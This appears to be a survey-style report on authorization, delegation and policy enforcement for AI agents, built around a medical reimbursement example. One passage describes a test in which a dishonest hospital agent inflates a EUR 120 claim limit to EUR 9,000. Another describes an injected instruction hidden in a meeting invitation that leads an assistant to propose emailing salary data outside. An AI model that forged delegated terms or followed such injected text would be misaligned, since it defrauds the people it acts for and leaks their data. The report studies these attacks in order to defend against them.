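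It would be reasonable to make the check stricter when more is at stake. A domain name and a long public history may be enough for a claim of EUR 120, while a claim for major surgery could wait until the insurer has confirmed the clinic's identity in another way. Exchanging keys in advance would also work, but as Rampalli points out, this still requires a special agreement during setup.

Neither proposal proves that whoever presents a grant holds the right key, so a deployment that combined them would still need a method such as DPoP or mutual TLS. The evidence for the two proposals is also uneven, because EMILIA has public test cases and PEDIGREE had none at the time of the comparison.

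Reece's tenth requirement covers actions that a person must approve when they happen, such as a large payment. The grant must contain this condition, and no agent may remove it when delegating. The approval must apply to one exact action and work only once. A refused request must not use up the approval. Otherwise, if a patient had approved a claim for EUR 112.40, an attacker could use up that approval by submitting a claim for EUR 112.41, which would be refused.

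The developers of EMILIA and of another system, OASNT, reported that their systems do not yet carry the approval condition along the delegation chain. Reece takes this as a sign that current token formats cannot express the condition, but the evidence is rather thin because OASNT's developer had not tried. Reece reports having an implementation that covers all ten requirements but has not yet published the details. In an IETF disclosure, Reece listed a US patent application dated 27 July 2026 as relevant to the requirements section. Companies may want to know the licensing terms before they build on it.

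Other drafts cover parts of the same problem. *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, 2026) proposes verifiable credentials that travel with an agent, so an organisation can check the agent's authority without registering it first. Scopes can only narrow, and the agent can reveal some attributes while hiding others. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that carries evidence of the delegation chain into an exchange, so the user does not have to log in again. It is mainly for services that share an identity provider, so it would not help the foreign clinic much.

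### Testing the reimbursement chain

Donno and colleagues tested how well a receiving agent can verify authority that has passed through others. Their workflow has four parties: the three agents and a client that starts the request. The design keeps the identity of the current caller separate from the authority inherited from earlier hops. They compared four configurations, each of which adds a layer to the one before:

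| Configuration | Added layer | Median security processing time | 95th percentile | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | None | 0.02 ms | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed information about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 1.47 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the inherited authority | 3.00 ms | 5.90 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 13.21 ms | 3,870 bytes |

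In C1, each agent signs a short description of its situation with its own private key. For instance, the hospital's agent includes the claim's reference number and whether it has validated the treatment. The next agent verifies the signature and checks that it comes from the expected caller.

C2 adds a record that travels along the whole chain. It contains a hash of the authorised terms, the path of delegation, a period of validity and a single-use number. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data, so the insurer's agent can detect a changed amount by hashing the terms it received and comparing the result with the hash in the record. The record itself is protected by a keyed hash, which uses one secret key shared by all the components that create or check the record.

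In C3, the sender also signs each request, including its text, its recipient and the evidence attached to it. Each request has its own one-time number, separate from the one in the authorization record. If the hospital's agent sends a new, correctly signed request with an authorization that the insurer has already used, the request number is new, so the insurer can detect the reuse only from the authorization number.

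If any check fails, the receiving agent neither acts on the request nor forwards it. Donno and colleagues tried 15 attacks, and the system rejected 14:

- impersonating the sender
- changing the request's text, the caller's information or the evidence of authority (three attacks)
- changing the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action (five attacks)
- adding an unauthorised hop or changing the destination (two attacks)
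- reusing a request or an authorization (two attacks)
- using expired evidence

They also ran each configuration 100 times without an attack and repeated five of the attacks 100 times each. The system accepted all 400 ordinary runs and rejected all 500 attacks. The repetitions show that the system treats the same input consistently, but not how likely it is to catch an untried attack.

In the attack that succeeded, the researchers added `approve_reimbursement` to the scope that the patient's agent had given the hospital's agent. The program that checks the path compared only the order of the participants and the final destination. It accepted the change because both were correct. In symbols, for a delegation path *D*,

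VerifyPath(*D*) = 1 ⇏ Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ.

The test covered only this check. In a complete request, an outsider without the shared key could not have made the change, because the keyed hash would no longer match. The hash would not stop a participant who has the key.

### From EUR 120 to EUR 9,000

Donno and colleagues examined that case in a separate experiment. They gave the hospital's agent its own signing key and the shared key, and had it act dishonestly:

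1. The agent receives a valid authorization for up to EUR 120 and changes the maximum to EUR 9,000.
2. It calculates a new hash of the changed terms and puts it into the record.
3. It adds its genuine delegation to the insurer's agent and recalculates the keyed hash with the shared key.
4. It signs new caller information and a new request with its own private key.

The insurer's agent accepted the request. The signatures, hashes and delegation path all passed, as did the insurer application's own checks.

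None of the cryptography had failed. The signature showed that the hospital's agent had sent the request, and the keyed hash showed that someone with the shared key had produced the record. But the patient's agent and the hospital's agent both had that key, so the hash could not show whether the terms were still the ones the patient's agent had written.

The prototype has other limits. The path was fixed in advance, so the agents never had to find or choose a partner. The experiment did not cover distributing, replacing or revoking keys. The agents kept their lists of used numbers in memory and lost them on restart. Nobody tested what happens if two copies of a request arrive at the same moment or reach different copies of the same agent.

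The timings come from one Windows computer and exclude the network. Even so, a median of 5 milliseconds is small for a task that calls language models. The message grew to more than seven times its original size, but 3.9 kilobytes is manageable.

### Signatures from the origin

The simplest way to stop the EUR 9,000 claim is for the patient's agent to sign the terms with its private key. The hospital's agent could then read and forward the terms, but the insurer's agent would detect any change. In the experiment, the patient's agent already had a suitable key, which it used to sign its caller information.

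This protects the original terms but doesn't stop a later agent from granting more than they allow. Suppose the original terms allow claims of up to EUR 120, but the hospital's agent delegates to the billing helper and signs a statement that allows up to EUR 9,000. The signature is genuine, so the insurer can detect the problem only by comparing the statement with the original terms. It therefore needs a signature from every party that delegates and must compare the scopes at every hop.

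Donno and colleagues mention macaroons as another option because the hospital's agent could not raise the limit in one. But the insurer would have to create the macaroon itself or share the root key with the patient's agent. They also point to Lineage, where the server protecting the resource controls the delegation chain and checks that scopes only narrow. These designs require more work on keys, credentials or policies than a single shared secret does.

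In the experiment, the patient's agent counts as the origin because it writes the terms, not the patient. If a forged invoice leads the agent to write EUR 9,000, the agent's signature will still be valid. Having the patient sign the terms on a trusted surface like AP2's would close this gap.

The same approach could strengthen the chaining specification. When the hospital's server signs a grant for the insurer, it could enclose the patient's original signed terms with its own translation. The insurer could then check that the translation is no wider than the original. But an ordinary signature covers the whole text, so the hospital can no longer remove the mention of the suspected fracture without invalidating the signature. A credential that can hide individual fields, such as those Diaconu proposes, would let the insurer verify the EUR 120 without seeing the diagnosis.

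## Why secure systems can become insecure when connected

Connecting the hospital and the insurer can give someone inside the hospital access that the hospital's rules forbid, even if both organisations translate every scope correctly and verify every signature. This happens when a path leads out of the hospital through one permitted link and back in through another.

### A merger with two reasonable links

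*The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* (Gong and Qian, 1993) represents each system as a directed graph. Each point is a user and the one file they own, and an arrow from Alice to Bob means that Alice can read Bob's file. Access passes along a chain of arrows. If Bob can also read Carol's file, Alice can read it indirectly, because Bob could copy it into his own. Within one system, two users can never read each other's files, even indirectly, so the graph has no cycles.

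Administrators then add links between systems. A connection is secure if it satisfies two principles:

- **Autonomy:** any access that a system allowed on its own remains possible.
- **Security:** any access that a system forbade on its own remains impossible, even indirectly.

Let *A*ᵢ⁺ be all the direct and indirect accesses within system *i* before the connection, and *B*⁺ all those in the connected whole. For any two users *u* and *v* of the same system *i*, the two principles together require that

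(*u*, *v*) ∈ *B*⁺ if and only if (*u*, *v*) ∈ *A*ᵢ⁺.

In Gong and Qian's example, a corporation buys a research organisation. Alice, a project supervisor there, can read Bob's files, but Bob cannot read hers. At the corporation, Diana is secretary to Charles, the vice president for research, and can read his files. After the merger, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project papers. Somebody also lets Bob read Diana's files. Bob can now reach Alice's files:

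Bob → Diana → Charles → Alice

Either link would be secure alone, but together they close a loop, so everyone on it can reach everyone else. For instance, Charles can now read Diana's files through Alice and Bob, although the corporation had not allowed this.

The security principle preserves only prohibitions that existed before the connection. If the administrators add only the link from Bob to Diana, Bob can read the vice president's files through her. The connection still counts as secure because neither organisation had a rule about Bob and Charles. Administrators can list forbidden accesses between systems, but in the basic model this list blocks only direct access.

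### Checking links and choosing among them

To check a proposed connection, a program follows the arrows to find every indirect access in the whole graph, then looks for any that an individual system forbids. For *n* users this takes at most on the order of *n*³ simple steps. With 1,000 users that is about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

If the check fails, the administrators have to drop some links, and choosing which ones is much harder than running the check. There may be no safe set of links that contains all the others. In the merger, for example, each link is safe alone, but the two together are not. The administrators could add links one at a time and skip any that causes a violation. This is fast, but an early link may block two later ones that would have been more useful.

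Gong and Qian prove that finding the safe set with the most links is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They show this by translating a known hard problem, feedback arc set, into a question about links. That problem asks for the smallest number of arrows to remove from a graph so that no cycle remains. The translation works as follows:

1. Replace each point *u* with a tiny system of two users, in which *u*₁ can access *u*₂ but not the reverse.
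2. Turn each arrow from *u* to *v* into a link from *u*₂ to *v*₁.
3. Any cycle in the original graph now lets some *u*₂ reach its own *u*₁, which is a violation.

Keeping the most links is therefore the same as removing the fewest arrows, and a fast method for one would solve the other.

Accepting a nearly optimal set of links does not make the problem much easier. Suppose a fast method always came within *K* links of the best set. If it were run on *K* + 1 separate copies of the same problem together, it would fall short by at most *K* links in total, so it would solve at least one copy perfectly. No such method exists unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

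These results concern the worst case. With twenty proposed links, a computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations. Administrators must also decide what to maximise. In one of Gong and Qian's examples, dropping one link allows two others to stay, but keeping that link instead of the two gives users more total access, counting indirect access. Maximising total access is also NP-complete in general, but it is easy if each system is a simple ranking, like military classification levels, and the links alone form no cycle.

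### Trees and rings

To check the whole graph, someone must have all of it, and independent organisations may not want to show each other their internal permissions. Gong and Qian prove that checking each connected pair is enough if the systems form a star, with one hub and no links between the others.

A path that starts and ends in the hub may make detours through other systems. Each detour has to return directly from the system it entered, because that system has no other neighbour. The check on the hub and that system guarantees that the hub already allowed access from the point where the detour left to the point where it came back. Every detour can therefore be replaced with a path inside the hub, which means the hub already allowed access from the start of the whole path to its end. A similar argument covers paths that start and end in one of the outer systems, and the result extends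 to any tree. A network without rings can therefore add members one at a time, with one new check for each.

In a ring, a path can leave through one neighbour and return through another. Suppose the hospital's records agent may read the billing agent's files, but the billing agent may not read medical records. The hospital, the insurer and the company that runs the patient's agent then agree on one link for each pair:

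| Pair | New link | Purpose | Effect of this link alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and insurer | Billing agent → claims agent | Follow the progress of claims | No path leads back into the hospital |
| Insurer and company | Claims agent → patient's agent | See the documents behind a claim | No path leads back to the insurer |
| Company and hospital | Patient's agent → records agent | Fetch the X-ray report | The patient's agent can also reach billing files, but nobody in the hospital gains access |

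Every pair passes the check. With all three links in place, the billing agent can reach the medical records:

Billing agent → claims agent → patient's agent → records agent

The hospital agreed to only two of these links and may not know about the one between the insurer and the company. It can still protect itself by assuming that everything outside is connected. Whenever one link leads out from *u* and another leads in to *v*, the hospital requires that *u* could already access *v*. Any path that leaves the hospital and returns then ends at a point that its starting point could already reach, however many organisations it passes through. The billing agent fails this test, so the hospital would have to refuse one of the two links. The rule is strict, because the hospital would have to do this even if the insurer and the company were not connected.

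### Predicting where a right can go

Gong and Qian's graph stays fixed, but in a working system people keep granting rights and creating accounts. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) ask whether one can tell if a right could ever leak. They describe a system by an access matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the rights in the cells. Commands change the matrix. For example, one might check that Sam owns a file and then give Joe the right to read it. Other commands delete rights, or create and destroy users, programs and files.

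Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every such system. Their proof uses access rights to build a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited memory tape. Each program in the matrix stands for one cell of the tape, and "own" rights put the cells in order. Rights that a program has over itself record the symbol in its cell and mark the machine's position and state. Each command carries out one step of the machine and creates a new program when the machine needs more tape. A certain right appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

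It does not follow that nobody can analyse a particular system. Several restrictions make the question decidable:

- If no command can create anything, an algorithm exists, but it probably takes exponential time in the worst case.
- If every command performs only one operation, the problem is NP-complete. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the original proof of this wrongly ignored deletions, and they corrected it. The main undecidability result stands.
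- In the Graham-Denning scheme, an early design in which owners decide who may use their files, Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, give an algorithm that takes cubic time. They call it a myth that the question is undecidable for owner-controlled access in general.
- O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, a textbook excerpt, describes a 1976 system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder for which the time grows only in proportion to the system's size.

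The problem remains undecidable even when deletion is forbidden, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University. Gong and Qian (1996) report in *Computational issues in secure interoperation* that secure connection is also undecidable in a general setting.

Agent platforms constantly create new agents, so they cannot rely on a ban on creation. Under the attenuation rule, agents can pass on only rights they hold, so a right can reach only those agents that a series of permitted delegations connects to a current holder. An ordinary graph search can find them. The analysis becomes difficult again if the platform also has commands that grant rights under other conditions, such as giving every member of a project access to its files.

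### Information flow and feedback

Information can escape without anyone reading a forbidden file, for example if a public status page changes whenever a doctor enters a diagnosis. Noninterference requires that confidential actions have no effect on what outsiders can observe. For systems that make random choices, a common version requires that whatever an outsider sees be possible under every confidential input.

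Two components can each meet this requirement and still leak everything when connected. Here is an invented example with single bits:

1. A status service picks a random bit *k* and sends it to the hospital's confidential side. It receives a confidential bit *x* in return and publishes 1 if *x* and *k* differ, or 0 if they match. An outsider who sees a 1 learns nothing about *x*, because *k* could have been either value.
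2. A second component receives *k* and a diagnosis *d*, which is also 0 or 1. It returns *x* = *d* if *k* is 0, and the opposite of *d* if *k* is 1. It publishes nothing, so it is secure too.
3. When the hospital connects the two, the status service always publishes *d*.

The outsider was uncertain only because every combination of *x* and *k* was possible. For each diagnosis, the second component produces only half of those combinations.

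*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* (McLean, 1994) shows which versions of the requirement still hold under which kinds of connection. In a cascade, one component's output becomes the next one's input. With feedback, as in the example, the second component's output also returns to the first. The table assumes that both components have the same property.

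| Property | Requirement | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Every confidential history is compatible with every public one | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Any possible run is still possible without its confidential events | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | The confidential inputs of one run are compatible with the public events of any other | Survives | Can fail |
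| Generalized noninference | The public events of any run are also possible without confidential inputs | Survives | Can fail |

In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) also proved that connecting components without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a method of connecting them that preserves it with feedback. The difference between connections with and without feedback resembles the one between rings and trees, but here two components are enough for noninterference to fail, even if each has been checked thoroughly.

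A designer can also choose a stronger property. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proposed one called restrictiveness, which survives any form of composition, according to *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002). Separability does too, but it is too strict to allow a confidential log of public events, which a hospital would probably want to keep. The "perfect security property" in *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) allows such a log and still survives composition. All of these properties concern what is possible, not how likely it is, so an outsider may still be able to make good guesses about confidential information.

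Common tools don't necessarily guarantee that programs that are secure separately will be secure together. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, shows that two programs can each meet the security condition behind several practical tools, including Jif and JSFlow, but violate it when they run side by side.

Rules that change with circumstances can also leak information. *Noninterference with Local Policies* (Eggert, Schnoor and Wilke, 2012) describes a system with two parts, each secure under its own policy. In the hospital, one policy might let an assistant message patients normally, and the other might forbid it once an administrator secretly opens an investigation. A patient who gets a message then knows there is no investigation. To keep the investigation secret, the hospital would always have to forbid these messages.

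### Rules that survive new components

Some kinds of rules avoid these problems. Diekmann, Posselt and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Security Policies using Host Attributes*, study network policies that list which computers may communicate. They require every security rule to be monotonic, meaning that removing a permitted connection can never break the rule. An administrator can combine several such rules without conflict by requiring the network to satisfy all of them. The administrator can always repair a violation by removing connections, provided that a network with no connections would satisfy the rule.

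There may be several ways to fix a network that allows a forbidden connection. If computer 1 must not reach computer 3 but can do so through computer 2, removing either connection solves the problem. Diekmann and colleagues verified their results by machine, but the results cover additional rules for one known network. Connecting two networks adds permitted connections, and monotonicity doesn't guarantee that these are safe. It also doesn't guarantee availability, since removing a connection may stop a service from working.

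In *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security*, Datta, Franklin and colleagues restrict components instead. Each program can affect shared resources only through a fixed set of interfaces, but may combine calls to them in any way. If every interface preserves some property, it holds no matter which programs join later, including hostile ones. In the reimbursement example, the property might be that nobody pays more than the patient's limit. If every interface that can trigger a payment checks the limit, the hospital doesn't need to know how a new agent works before letting it in.

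Properties of a single component also still hold when systems are connected. For example, "The insurer's agent sends a receipt only after it gets a claim" remains true whoever else is present. But "If the hospital's agent gets a receipt, the insurer has the claim" may become false, because a newcomer could forge a receipt. Proving this second statement also requires the interfaces to prevent senders from using a false identity.

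A security proof holds only for the interfaces that somebody checked. Datta and colleagues examined a protocol that lets a computer prove to another party what software it has loaded. The protocol relied on a protected list that only software already on the list could extend. A later version of the standard added an instruction, `latelaunch`, that let unlisted software write to the list. An attacker could then add entries for programs that had never run. A new tool for agents could also break an existing guarantee, so a company should check the tool against its existing guarantees before making it available.

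### Agents that form links as they work

Administrators can review a planned merger for months, but an agent may choose a new service during a task. The system can still check the new link using Gong and Qian's model, in which a link from *u* to *v* gives everyone who can reach *u* access to everything that *v* can reach. The system should refuse the link if it would allow any access that one of the organisations forbids internally.

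As with shared budgets, the system has to check and open a new link in one indivisible step, or two agents could open the two merger links at the same moment. Gong and Qian also suggest leaving some choices until run time. If two permitted links are dangerous only together, the system could keep whichever one somebody uses first. This avoids an arbitrary decision in advance, but a manipulated agent could use an unimportant link first to block a useful one.

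Information can keep spreading after the link it came through is closed. In the ring, the patient's agent might fetch the X-ray report in the morning and then close its link to the hospital. In the afternoon, the insurer's claims agent reads the files held by the patient's agent, and the hospital's billing agent then reads the claims agent's files. The three links are never all open at once, but the report still reaches the billing agent. The check would have to count a closed link for as long as the agent that used it keeps what it read.

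Routing all requests through a gateway turns the network into a star, so each new agent only has to be checked against the gateway. However, the gateway has to keep different requests apart. If everyone can read and write a shared workspace there, the pairwise checks will fail almost immediately. Agents must also have no other connection to each other, because an inbox or web page that two of them share is enough to form a ring.

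The model treats access as all or nothing, so a link that allows claims up to EUR 120 looks the same as one that allows claims up to EUR 9,000. It cannot detect two links that are each within a limit but exceed it together. It also ignores the content of what is passed on, so if the claims agent passes on only the words "claim accepted", the graph still shows a path to the medical records and the check raises a false alarm.

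The model can also miss dangerous paths because it leaves out prompt injection. Including it would require an arrow from everyone who can write to an agent to everything the agent can do. If agents freely exchange messages, almost everyone could then reach everything, and the check would reject nearly every connection. The check would be useful only if enforcement points limited what each agent can do in response to a message.

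## Combining and enforcing the rules of several governance layers

Limiting what an agent can do is harder when several parties have rules on the same action. Suppose the insurer's agent is about to pay EUR 112.40 for invoice H-2291 into the patient's account ending in 4417. At least five governance layers apply to this payment (the rules are invented):

| Layer | Rule | This payment |
|---|---|---|
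| Patient | At most EUR 120, only to the account ending in 4417 | Permitted |
| Operator of the patient's agent | The patient must confirm a claim before it goes out | Permitted if there is a record of the confirmation |
| Hospital | The claim must match a treatment that the hospital has confirmed | Permitted |
| Insurer | The agent may pay up to EUR 500 for outpatient diagnostics without a claims adjuster | Permitted |
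| Data-protection law | No more health data than the payment requires | Permitted if the bank transfer does not mention the fracture |

The insurer's rule alone would let the agent pay EUR 300. The combined rule has to keep the patient's EUR 120 limit, even though the insurer runs the agent and makes the payment.

### Four ways to combine decisions

Let *S*ᵢ be the set of actions that layer *i* permits. If all layers must permit an action, the combined rule allows

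*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ.

The combined rules stay within every layer's limits, as when a grant narrows along a chain. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent and its tools. Each of the agent's effective permissions must be both granted to the agent and declared by the tool.

The drawback is that a layer blocks any action for which it has no rule. Data-protection law, for instance, contains no list of permitted payments. Many systems therefore allow an action if at least one layer permits it and none refuses it. This enforces prohibitions, but not limits that exist only as a list of permissions. If the patient's grant permits "claims up to EUR 120", a program may treat a payment of EUR 300 as not covered by the grant rather than refused by it, and the insurer's permission is then enough.

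If an action is allowed whenever any layer permits it, the most permissive layer determines the outcome. Giving precedence to the most specific rule instead means that a rule about one invoice overrides a rule about all payments.

| Combination rule | The patient refuses EUR 300, the insurer permits it | The patient's grant does not cover EUR 300, the insurer permits it | Preserves every layer's limits? |
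|---|---|---|---|
| All must permit | Refused | Refused | Yes |
| Any refusal wins | Refused | Paid | Only limits written as refusals |
| Any permission wins | Paid | Paid | No |
| Most specific wins | Refused, because the patient's rule covers a single invoice | Paid | No, because a specific permission defeats a general ban |

Favouring the more specific rule is less harmful when it only breaks ties. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) ranks refusal above requiring approval, and requiring approval above permission. It uses specificity only to choose between rules with the same effect, so a narrow permission cannot override a general ban. Other systems select the policy text most similar to the request. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that this introduces chance into a decision that should be deterministic.

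*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) ranks the layers instead. Progent is a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against written rules. It applies the highest-priority policy first and moves on to the next only if the first neither allows nor forbids the call. A lower layer can therefore never permit what a higher one forbids. But if the insurer's policy comes first and explicitly allows payments up to EUR 500, Progent never checks those payments against the patient's limit.

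Shi and colleagues also state that the combined policy allows no more than the higher policy does alone. This doesn't follow from their definitions, because the lower policy can allow calls that the higher one does not mention. Only the higher policy's explicit prohibitions are certain to remain in force. An organisation that uses this scheme should probably write every layer's limits as prohibitions and put the permissions in the last policy.

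### Requirements that conflict with prohibitions

Prohibitions never conflict with each other, because an agent that does nothing obeys them all. Conflicts become possible once a layer requires an action. Suppose the hospital's contract requires every payment notice to include the diagnosis, while a privacy rule forbids the insurer's agent to send the diagnosis. If *R* is the set of required actions and *F* the set of forbidden ones, the agent can comply with both rules only if *R* ∩ *F* is empty. Here, both sets include sending the diagnosis. The agent breaks the privacy rule if it sends the diagnosis, and breaks the contract if it leaves the diagnosis out or sends no notice.

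If one refusal is enough to block an action, the system favours privacy and breaches the contract with every notice. This may be the right choice, but somebody should make it deliberately. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a higher authority set named priorities between particular rules, such as "the privacy rule outranks this contract clause". It also allows dispensations, which release someone from a duty.

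Common policy languages support little of this. According to the same paper, a prohibition always overrides a permission in Cedar, and the language cannot express duties. XACML, an older standard, can attach duties to a decision as instructions for the enforcement point, but it does not track whether anyone carries them out.

Sometimes a different action serves both purposes. An invoice number would let the hospital look up the diagnosis in its own records, but a person with authority over the contract would have to accept the substitution. It is best to find such conflicts before the first payment, and some policy logics can check for them. Vaguer rules are harder to check. *From Alignment to Access Control* finds that no existing method offers formal guarantees when a soft rule about content is combined with a strict access rule. For example, "explain the decision fully to the patient"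 could conflict with a ban on disclosing the adjuster's notes.

### Adding delegation to an organisation's existing rules

An insurer already has rules about which employees may handle which claims, and rewriting them all for agents would be a lot of work. Ibrahim and Li's *Overlaying Governance* instead adds delegation on top of the existing rules.

Ibrahim and Li start from relationship-based access control, in which the policy is a graph. Its nodes are people, groups and objects, and its labelled arrows record facts such as "Dana is an adjuster for the outpatient folder". Further rules derive permissions from these facts, for example that an adjuster for a folder may open every claim in it. To decide on a request, the system looks for a suitable path through the graph. Google's authorization system Zanzibar works this way, as does OpenFGA, the open-source system that Ibrahim and Li use.

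The overlay adds agents, sessions and scopes to the graph. A scope here is an area of work, such as a project or department, and not a list of actions as in a token. For Dana's agent, the new arrows might record the following:

1. Dana delegates to the insurer's agent until 18:00.
2. The agent starts a session.
3. The session belongs to the scope "outpatient claims".
4. The folder with the patient's claim belongs to the same scope.

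The agent may open the claim because someone who may open it has delegated that permission to the agent, and because the agent is working in the right scope. If either condition stops being true, the agent loses access.

The composition operator makes this change for each permission that the insurer selects. Let *H* be the set of principals who hold the permission under the old rules. Let *D* be the agents that a valid chain of delegations connects to a person in *H*, and *Q* the agents with an active session in a matching scope. The new set of holders is

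*H* ∪ (*D* ∩ *Q*).

The operator only adds to the rules and deletes nothing. Ibrahim and Li prove two main results about it:

- **Preservation:** people have a permission after the change exactly when they had it before.
- **Soundness:** if an agent has a permission on an object, there is a person who holds the original permission, a valid chain of delegations from that person to the agent, and an active session in a matching scope.

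The proofs rest on six assumptions:

1. The new names do not already occur in the old rules.
2. Every delegation chain starts with a person.
3. That person holds the original permission.
4. No agent is already a principal under the old rules.
5. The definitions are not circular, so the system can always evaluate them.
6. If an agent's permission passes from a folder to its contents, the original permission does too.

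A company could easily break the fourth assumption. For example, if the insurer once gave its agent an ordinary employee account, the agent is already in *H* and needs no delegation.

The soundness theorem guarantees that *some* authorised person stands at the start of a chain, but not that the agent is currently working for that person. Suppose Dana and her colleague Erik both delegate to the same agent, and only Erik may open a certain sensitive claim in their shared scope. Under the published rules, a check covers the agent, the permission and the object, but not the person behind the current task. The agent would therefore pass the check for that claim while working for Dana, which makes it a confused deputy. Using a separate agent identity for each person or task would prevent this.

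The theorem also doesn't show that each sub-agent receives less authority than its parent. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of this attenuation, and of combining several organisations' policies, to future work. The insurer could enter the patient's EUR 120 as a condition on a delegation, since OpenFGA can evaluate conditions at each check, but the enforcement point would then have to supply the correct amount.

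Ibrahim and Li tested the overlay's speed on artificial datasets of 13 sizes, modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with the overlay and 5.3 without it. The mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks became much slower. Updates may account for part of the slowdown, because only the runs with the overlay included them. The median time to record a new delegation with its session ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds, depending on the case.

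### Six places for an enforcement point

A correct combined rule still needs a place where a program can apply it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six, which are shown here for the insurer's payment:

| Placement | What it sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | The proposed tool, amount and account | Calls that take another route; the current state of the claim |
| Guard in the program that coordinates the agents | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | Anything outside that program |
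| Wrapper around the payment tool | The exact amount and account | Earlier steps; hidden side effects of the tool |
| Gateway or tool server | The token, the operation and the claim it concerns | The task; whether outside text influenced the call |
| Sandbox or operating system | Files, processes and network connections | Whether the payment suits the task |
| The payment service itself | The payment and the credential | Often everyone except the last caller |

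A guard close to the model has more context but is easier to bypass. A payment service can stop every payment, but it often cannot identify who the agent is acting for.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant asked to summarise the week's meetings. Text hidden in an invitation leads it to propose emailing salary data to an outside address.

- A guard beside the model sees the proposed email and can block it, but does nothing if a sub-agent calls the email tool directly.
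- A wrapper around the email tool sees the outside address, but cannot distinguish this email from one that the user requested.
- A gateway sees a valid token. Unless the token also carries the delegation chain, the gateway must either refuse all outside emails or let this one through.
- The coordinating program can recognise that the user asked only for a summary and that the request came from an invitation.
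- A check in the email service can stop a call that went around the coordinating program.

The insurer would therefore need at least two of these points. The coordinating program could check that the hospital has confirmed the treatment, and the payment service could enforce the amount and the beneficiary. The hospital's rule depends on an earlier step, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that ordinary access control, content filters and human approval cannot enforce such rules by themselves.

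When there are several enforcement points, each may decide on partial information. Tallam proposes making the decision once, with access to the whole delegation chain and the session history. The network, the identity system, the device and the data store then each carry out their part, and the action goes ahead only if every part involved confirms. One failed component can therefore stop all payments. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the system can pause it, refer it to a person, change its arguments, postpone it, undo it or narrow the agent's rights.

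### Progent and AgentBound in tests

Progent enforces policies on an agent's tool calls. A language model drafts a policy from the user's task and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. A change that allows no new calls takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval, so a manipulated language model cannot give the agent more rights on its own.

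Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. In these runs, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of rights to simulate a careless user. The results therefore show that the language model drafted good policies, but they do not test the guarantee that rights cannot grow without approval. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

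*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and because a malicious tool result could trigger an update that relaxes those policies. The approval step addresses the risk of a malicious update if the approver notices the problem. The guarantees still depend on the quality of the policies, because Progent enforces a policy even when it is too broad.

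*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) places the boundary around the tool server, without requiring changes to the server itself. The server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves specific folders and web addresses, and an isolated container blocks everything else.

A language model can draft the manifest to make adoption easier. Bühler and colleagues sent drafts for 96 servers to their developers. They report an accuracy of 80.9%, but only 21 developers gave a verdict, of whom 17 accepted the draft. In a separate comparison covering 48 servers, 96.5% of the individual entries matched manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand. Most of the mismatches were missing permissions, which would stop a server from doing legitimate work but not give it excess access.

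AgentBound stopped nine test attacks, including one by a map server that secretly switched to another web address. It added less than a millisecond to each operation and a few tenths of a second when a server started. It could not stop an attack that redirected cryptocurrency transfers through a permitted service. Similarly, if AgentBound were applied to the insurer's payment tool, it could ensure that the tool contacts only the insurer's bank, but not that the money goes to the patient.

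### Instruction rankings inside models

AI developers also train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, application developers and users. Each instruction has a level of authority, and the model should give priority to the one with the higher level.

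OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions in situations that their instructions do not cover. The new version is organised around five values, and faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A new part covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

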